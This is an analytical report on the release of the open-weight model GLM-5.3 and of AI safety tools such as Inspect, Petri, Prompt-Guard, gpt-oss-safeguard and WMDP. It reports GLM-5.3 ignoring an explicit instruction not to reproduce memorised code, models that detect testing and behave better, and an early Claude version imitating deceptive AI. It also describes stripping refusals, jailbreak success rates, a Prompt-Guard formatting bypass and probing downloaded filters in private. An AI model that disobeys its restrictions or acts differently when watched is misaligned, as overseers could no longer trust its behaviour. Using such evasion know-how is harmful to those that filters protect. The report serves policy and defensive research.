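The tests could make the model look more dangerous than it is, because the JavaScript engine ran without the other protections of a real browser and the model may have read about the known flaws during training. Irregular found direct evidence of the second problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way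 to correct answers* (2026).

But memory can't explain everything. Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to look for flaws that nobody had reported. It found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a working attack, and the researchers found others in drivers and network equipment. Because skilled people took part, this result is weak evidence of what a beginner could do, but it does show that the model can help with new flaws as well as old ones.

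Cost is unlikely to stop many attackers, because they can rent computers or use a hosted copy of the model. Tom's Hardware pointed out that running the full model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which is an obstacle for someone who wants to run it at home. The Japanese institute estimated that its whole set of 41 tasks costs $679 at ordinary prices, or about $17 per task.

### How well the safeguards held

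According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it refuses openly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. But Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not work on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic also altered a copy of the weights, and the resulting model refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work. An altered copy of Flash refused 14%.

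Irregular's results are even less reassuring, because Irregular tested the official version and the model refused none of the offensive tasks. This isn't necessarily a contradiction. GLM-5.3, like GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, may respond more to how a request sounds than to what fulfilling it would do. Z.ai had said its safeguards could distinguish harmful activity from authorised security testing, but a model running on someone else's computer cannot check whether the testing is authorised.

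As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in these findings, and Tom's Hardware noted that the company was considering a stock market listing when it published them. CAISI, the Japanese institute and Z.ai itself found much the same capabilities, so those results don't depend on Anthropic's word. Irregular's tests give some support to the findings on safeguards. The comparison with Claude deserves the most caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product against a rival's.

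Fasano and colleagues also wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That fairly describes what a determined attacker would face, but it is too strong an account of what Z.ai did, since Z.ai trained the model to refuse and users of the official version do get refusals.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when reporters asked about Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times. It had already conceded part of the criticism before the release by admitting that it could not control modified copies.

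### What the delay achieved

The two-week delay was too short to help much with repairs. At launch, Z.ai had publicly disclosed only about 2% of the flaws it had found. If a maintainer received a report on 14 August and repaired the flaw in two weeks, the repair would have come out on the same day as the weights. At the usual pace, users would then have needed until mid-October to install it. Z.ai may have sent some reports earlier, which would have helped.

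It is harder to judge whether Z.ai made the model safer in that time. None of the 16 benchmarks in the model card measures safeguards. If Z.ai had published refusal rates from 14 August and from the day of release, outsiders could see what the extra work had changed. Early users complained that GLM-5.3 refused more than GLM-5.2, so Z.ai may well have strengthened the training. But any safeguards it added to the weights were still easy to remove, and improvements to its screening and monitoring protected only people who used its own service.

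The delay also ended before most outside testers had reported. CAISI's assessment came 20 days after 28 August, Anthropic's 32 days after and the Japanese institute's 63 days after. Moonshot had done better a month earlier by letting the British and American institutes test Kimi K3 before it published the weights. Z.ai could have done the same and published its weights a few weeks later. It would have lost some time to competitors, but its customers could have kept using the hosted model.

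The delay did give defenders two weeks' warning that a much stronger open model was coming. It also made Z.ai the subject of public discussion about how to release such a model, and a commentator quoted by Baptista and Chen saw the launch as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. If other developers now expect to hold back their strongest models for testing, the precedent could be more useful than the delay itself.

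Z.ai could have chosen a longer-lasting safeguard by publishing a version trained without the cyber tasks and keeping the full version for its partners and its code-scanning service. The published version would still have picked up some hacking ability from ordinary programming tasks, and somebody else could have added the missing training, as Z.ai itself had done to GLM-5.2. But adding that training takes suitable tasks, expertise and a lot of computing power, so it is harder than removing refusals.

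### Misuse and defence since August

Most of what is known about GLM-5.3 comes from tests, and there is much less evidence of its use in real attacks. Attackers were already using open AI tools before its release. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute cited a case in which attackers put an open-weight model on cloud computers they had hijacked. Neither report names GLM-5.3, but victims usually can't tell which model an intruder used, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attackers haven't used it.

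The evidence that the release helps defenders is incomplete too. Hugging Face's investigation used GLM-5.2, and Z.ai found the 2,436 flaws before it published GLM-5.3's weights. It could have found those flaws without ever releasing the model. The case for publishing depends on what defenders do with their own copies, such as searching code that they can't send to an outside company.

Several kinds of evidence would make it possible to judge the release properly:

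- the partners' findings during the two weeks, and what Z.ai changed because of them
- the number of flaws that defenders have found and repaired with downloaded copies
- confirmed attacks in which investigators recovered the model or its logs
- for each of those attacks, whether an older open model could have done the same job

Estimating marginal risk requires the last item, which is also the hardest to get. Investigators could at least find out whether the newer model was necessary by rerunning the recovered requests on GLM-5.2 in a closed environment.

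### What can still be done after release

Signing the files protects people who want the original model. As with digital identity documents, the developer signs a list of hashes, in this case a hash of each file. Anyone who downloads a copy can recalculate the hashes and check the signature, and the check fails if even one number in the weights has changed. The Open Source Security Foundation released a common method for this in 2025. Signatures can stop a criminal from passing off a tampered copy as the original, but they don't stop people from knowingly downloading an altered one.

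Hosting sites can remove copies advertised as lacking safeguards, or make users identify themselves before downloading. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on an abusive message board. People who already had the file kept it, and the same would happen with GLM-5.3. Removal would still keep such copies from some casual users, who tend to take whatever appears first in a search. But security researchers use altered models for authorised tests, so a site might do better to restrict these copies to verified accounts than to delete them all.

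Companies that run the model for others can do more to prevent misuse than the sites that store it. Few people own computers that can run a model with 753 billion parameters, so many will send their requests to a hosting company. That company can restore most of the safeguards that are lost when people download the model, including filters, monitoring and account bans. Hosts can do this whatever their revenue, and governments or large customers could demand it from those that Z.ai's licence leaves out. Cloud companies can also watch for unexplained use of their most powerful chips, which might reveal a hijacked account running a model like this one.

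Incident reports have to come from these companies and from victims, since Z.ai can't see what happens on other people's computers. A useful report would give the exact model version, where the attacker ran it, which steps the model carried out without help and which safeguards it encountered. Reporting only that an attacker "used AI" doesn't help anyone decide about the next release.

Organisations that use GLM-5.3 for legitimate work also need to take precautions. Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Help Net Security relays the company's advice to test how reliably a model keeps to its restrictions before giving it wider access, and to check its reasoning and actions as well as its answers. Because GLM-5.3 is so good at breaking into systems, it would also be wise to run it on a machine that can't reach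 anything important.

Some commentators think defence is the only realistic policy. An article in Lawfare called efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommended that governments concentrate on securing their own systems and those of companies. That is largely right for GLM-5.3, because its weights are already public. It is less convincing for unpublished models, since even a few months of delay give defenders time to fix their systems.

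Tests of published models can help defenders decide what to repair first. Security teams already rank flaws by severity and by whether attackers are known to exploit them, but those rankings don't show what a particular AI model can do. The Japanese institute suggests starting with the flaws that a new open model has become able to exploit. A team would confirm from the test logs which flaw the model actually used. It would then check whether its own organisation runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it and whether anyone has installed the repair. The institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns against putting off a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw in one test.

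## Releasing safety tools: tests, filters and research software

The organisations that measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability needed test tasks and software to run and score them. People who build such tools must also decide whether to publish them. Publishing lets more people check AI models, but the questions in a public test can get into training data, and attackers can also use a program that finds a model's weaknesses. Toolmakers can publish the useful part and withhold the dangerous part, which is hard to do with model weights.

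### Test questions that end up in training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include the questions and answers in a public test. If it does, a model's score on that test partly measures memory. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI estimated this effect in "A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" (2024) by writing new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test of school mathematics, and keeping them private. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, though the best models did about as well on both sets.

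If the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge leak, a model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is. A developer could also train a model to fail those questions, so that it looks safe while still having the dangerous knowledge the test left out. The second error is worse, because it could lead someone to publish the model's weights.

Safety research can also affect models trained on it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic reported that an early version sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in transcripts from earlier safety research. The transcripts were public and had got into the training data.

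Test makers often put a canary string, a unique code, in every file so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. This fails if a developer doesn't look for the string, or if somebody copies the questions to another website without it.

### Publishing the framework without the questions

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released a testing framework called Inspect in May 2024. Inspect gives a model tasks, scores the results and keeps detailed logs. It can run almost any test.

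The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) gave two main reasons for making the platform free. Start-ups, academics and other governments could test models more easily, and they would do so in a consistent way. The AI Security Institute later listed the lack of shared measurement standards among the problems testers struggle with. A common framework makes it easier to find out why two laboratories report different scores for the same model.

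Other organisations adopted Inspect. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, reports more than 240 contributors to the software. METR built its own testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves".

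That remark also suggests roughly how much the release could help an attacker. A criminal group could use Inspect to find out which model is best at breaking into computers, and a developer could use the automatic scores to train a model to attack. But either could build something similar in a few months with ordinary programming skills, and Inspect itself contains no dangerous knowledge. Its companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests draws mostly on benchmarks that were already open. Legitimate testers stood to benefit much more than attackers, so this was one of the easier decisions to publish.

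### Automated audits

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, is a harder case because it actively looks for bad behaviour. It works like this:

1. A researcher describes a situation to test in ordinary language.
2. An "auditor" model plays the user, invents any tools the situation needs and talks to the target model. If the target refuses something, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.
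3. A "judge" model reads the conversation and scores it, by default on 36 scales such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains that models can misbehave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand, and that the company wanted more people to audit models. One experiment on how models use their written reasoning had taken its researchers more than an afternoon to build, and they recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. They also ran 111 sample instructions on 14 models from several companies, and published the instructions with the software.

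A tool that keeps trying after a refusal is also useful to someone who wants a harmful answer. One of Petri's sample instructions told the auditor to get a practical murder plan out of a fiction-writing assistant. Anthropic discussed four limitations of Petri, including unrealistic scenarios and inconsistent judges, but misuse was not among them.

The omission is odd, though the decision to publish still looks right. Running Petri against a closed model leaves a long trail of suspicious conversations that the developer can detect, and someone with an open-weight model can remove its refusals directly, without Petri. Before Petri, developers and outside testers had few good ways to check many behaviours quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute has since made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

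A more serious problem for Petri is that many models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Publication could make this worse if the sample scenarios get into training data. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes trying to make the scenarios more realistic with rewritten instructions and a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. But some models no longer noticed the opportunities to misbehave in the more realistic scenarios, which made those scenarios a weaker test.

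In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would accept Petri's results as neutral. Neutrality matters because the models Petri tests include those of Anthropic's competitors.

### The older argument over attack tools

Computer security experts had a similar dispute in the 1990s. In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched networks for known weaknesses. Some officials and network managers expected a wave of break-ins, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics. The wave didn't happen, and security teams now routinely use such scanners.

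Later tools did more harm. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, vetted buyers, but criminals used pirated copies. In April 2023 Microsoft linked ransomware associated with those copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Vetting gives little protection once a copy has leaked, and the same would be true of model weights.

AI versions of these tools have attracted criminals too. In 2025 the security company Check Point found people on underground forums discussing HexStrike AI, an open-source program that lets AI models operate hacking tools. Some claimed to have used it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix products, although this is hard to verify.

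SATAN mainly showed people where a weakness was, while Cobalt Strike does some of the skilled work of an attack by helping its user control computers after breaking in. A testing tool that reports a weakness without producing a usable attack is safer to publish, but it gives developers less evidence that the weakness is real.

### Does disclosure lead to more attacks?

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at Symantec, examined records from 11 million computers for "Before We Knew It" (2012) and found 18 software flaws that attackers had used before anyone publicly disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and afterwards their number increased up to 100,000-fold.

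Both sides of the dispute can use these results. Attackers had exploited the flaws for almost a year without the victims knowing, which is a good argument for disclosure. But far more attacks followed disclosure. The increase looks large partly because the early attacks were rare and aimed at a few targets. The study also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so it can't show how many of the later attacks would have happened without disclosure.

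Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra compared two ways of disclosing security flaws in "The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume" (2011), using security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When a flaw was disclosed immediately, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. In a 2015 study, Mitra and Ransbotham again found that attacks began sooner and spread more widely after immediate disclosure, but they found no effect on the total number.

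Disclosure also puts pressure on software companies to fix flaws. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that disclosure made a company almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

These studies suggest that how people disclose a flaw mostly affects when attacks happen. Earlier attacks do less damage if patches also arrive earlier, and private notice gives the software company time to prepare a patch. For this reason, the usual compromise in computer security is for researchers to tell the company first and publish after a fixed period.

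### How far the comparison carries

This compromise suits closed AI models fairly well. If an auditing tool finds a way to trick one, the tool's maker can tell the developer privately and wait for a fix, which protects every user at once. But the fix may be less complete than a software patch, because training a model to resist one trick can leave similar tricks working. An auditing tool therefore stays useful to attackers for longer than the details of a single flaw do.

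The comparison with other software is weaker for published weights, where the effect of disclosure depends on who is in danger. If a company uses an open model as its customer assistant, a warning that strangers can hijack the assistant is as useful as a warning about any other software, because the company can install a new version or add a filter. But nobody can repair the copies that attackers run. If testers discover that a published model is unexpectedly good at a dangerous task, publishing detailed instructions would mainly help people who want to use it for that task.

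In that case, testers can publish the finding and its severity while giving the method only to those who can act on it, such as hosting companies and the makers of vulnerable products. The case for holding back details is stronger in fields that have no equivalent of a patch, as Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out about biology.

### Filters that attackers can study

Anyone who can download a filter can practise getting past it in private, whereas every attempt leaves a record if the developer keeps the filter on its own servers.

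Suppose each variation of a harmful request has a 10% chance of getting past a filter, independently of the others. An attacker whose account is closed after three attempts has a 27% chance of success (1 − 0.9³). An attacker who downloads a copy of the filter can test 20 variations unseen, with an 88% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.9²⁰). A second, private filter that catches 90% of these prepared requests would cut the chance of success on the first real attempt to about 9%. In practice, two filters often miss the same things, so the improvement would be smaller.

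In July 2024 Meta published Prompt-Guard, a small filter meant to catch attempts to trick a model. Within about a week, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence compared the filter with the model it was built from and found a trivial formatting change that made it miss nearly every attack. Publishing the filter gave attackers an advantage, but it also helped defenders, because an outsider quickly found the flaw and reported it.

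OpenAI released a more flexible filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. Older filters are trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the rules behind the labels. This one takes a written policy and the text to be checked as input, then gives a decision and its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating and change its definition of cheating without retraining the filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents this flexibility as the main advantage and explains that the company also wanted feedback from safety researchers.

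ROOST, a non-profit that develops open safety tools and worked on the release, has the broader aim of letting organisations study and change the systems that moderate online discussion. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, it welcomed the filter as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". A release that cannot be withdrawn is dangerous when a model can help attackers, but it is attractive to a small website that might otherwise lose its filter when a supplier raises prices or closes.

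OpenAI recognised that people might use the filter as an ordinary chatbot, so it tested how safely the filter behaved in that role. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) adds that the company relied on its earlier worst-case study of gpt-oss because it had trained the filter without extra biological or cybersecurity data. This reasonably addresses what the filter would add to an attacker's abilities, but not the risk that attackers will practise getting past the filter.

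The design reduces that risk somewhat, because each website supplies its own policy and can keep it private. Text that gets past an attacker's copy of the filter under a different policy may not get past the website's. But some tricks confuse the underlying model whatever the policy is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which could include the internal filter that gpt-oss-safeguard imitates. OpenAI also runs smaller, faster filters before that one and trains its main models to refuse harmful requests.

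Websites that have no filter gain the most from the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. Those facing determined attackers should add a private filter as well. OpenAI notes that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Discord and several smaller organisations tested the model before its release, and ROOST held a hackathon for people building on it. This is evidence of interest, but not of how well the filter protects real websites.

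### Tools for examining a model's internals

Tools that help researchers understand what happens inside a model can also help people change how the model behaves, for better or worse.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It reduced one small model's score on their biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model also lost some harmless knowledge of introductory virology. The researchers acknowledged that the method doesn't stop people from putting the dangerous knowledge back into an open model. It is therefore more useful to the developer of a closed model, who controls any further training.

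### Publishing part of a tool

Partial publication can keep most of the benefit of openness if the dangerous part is small and separate. The main versions are:

| What the publisher releases | What it keeps back | Example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Dangerous test questions | A general framework such as Inspect | Other testers must write their own questions |
| A filter and sample policies | Its own filter and full policies | gpt-oss-safeguard | Some tricks work on both filters |
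| Most questions, and scores on the rest | The most sensitive questions | WMDP | The public questions can leak into training data |

In March 2026, OpenAI added to the second version by releasing policies for protecting teenagers from things such as violent content and dangerous challenges. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) states that these do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies. The release gives small developers a starting point without giving the complete text to people trying to evade OpenAI's own rules.

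WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the best documented case of a divided test. Li and colleagues complained that AI companies kept their tests of dangerous knowledge private, which prevented other researchers from working on ways to reduce such knowledge in models. Because publishing the most dangerous questions would have helped attackers, the team wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on topics close to the dangerous knowledge or leading up to it. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against export rules.

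The researchers kept 122 biology questions private because they considered them too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers removed dangerous knowledge from the models. This suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute for the private ones. The evidence is limited, because with only 122 questions, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

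Other developers have widely used the public part. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78.1% in biology and 64.6% in chemistry for an open-weight programming model from Meta. Llama 4 Maverick, an older open model, scored 86.4% and 76.5%. A developer can easily make this kind of marginal-risk comparison because the questions are public. However, the questions have been online since March 2024, so they may have been in the training data of any of these models.

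Public review also exposed defects. "Deep Ignorance", the study of filtered training data, found that models could answer some of the biology questions by spotting patterns in the options, without the relevant knowledge. A high score shows, at most, that a model has the knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the chemistry questions in November, cautions that they don't directly test whether a model could help someone develop or deploy a weapon.

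### Dividing a hazardous-knowledge test

Suppose an institute has written 1,000 multiple-choice questions about a dangerous subject. It could divide them as follows:

1. Experts from different organisations read every question and ask what somebody could learn from it, including from the wrong answers. If any expert objects, the question goes into a restricted group. Suppose this happens to 100 questions.
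2. The institute picks 200 of the other 900 at random and hides them too, although they are harmless.
3. It publishes the remaining 700 with a canary string and the scoring software.
4. A few approved testers run the 300 hidden questions and publish only the scores.

The harmless hidden questions help detect leaks. A model might do better on the public questions than on the restricted ones simply because the restricted ones are harder. The harmless hidden questions were randomly selected from the same 900 questions as the public ones, so they should be about as hard, and a large gap between a model's scores on these two groups is a much clearer sign of a leak. WMDP's private set can't provide this check because all its questions were chosen for their sensitivity.

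Four invented models show how to read the results:

| Model | Public (700) | Hidden, harmless (200) | Restricted (100) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 69% | 68% | The public score is a fair guide |
| B | 84% | 70% | 69% | The model has memorised public questions |
| C | 30% | 62% | 66% | Its developer trained it to fail the public questions |
| D | 45% | 44% | 70% | The public questions miss knowledge that the model has |

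For model B, a gap of about 7 points between the first two groups could be due to chance, so its gap of 14 points deserves investigation. Models C and D are the dangerous cases because a developer that looked only at the public scores would think both were safer than model A, though all three have learned roughly the same amount of the restricted material.

The testers also have to protect the hidden questions. They can run an open-weight model on their own computers, but testing a closed model means sending the questions to the developer's servers, so they need an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them. The institute should limit how often a developer can have a model tested, since a developer that sees a score after every small change could gradually tune the model to the hidden questions.

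Even so, hidden questions become less useful the more they are used. The institute could publish 50 of the harmless ones each year and write replacements. WMDP cost more than $200,000, or about $48 a question. At that price, 50 new questions would cost around $2,400. The institute can't publish the restricted questions, which is a reason to show them to as few people as possible.

The institute should also be careful about how it describes what it withheld. A list of restricted topics would create an attention hazard, because readers would learn which parts of the subject worry experts most. The institute can publish the number of restricted questions and each model's score on them, and discuss the topics privately with a developer that needs to fix its model.
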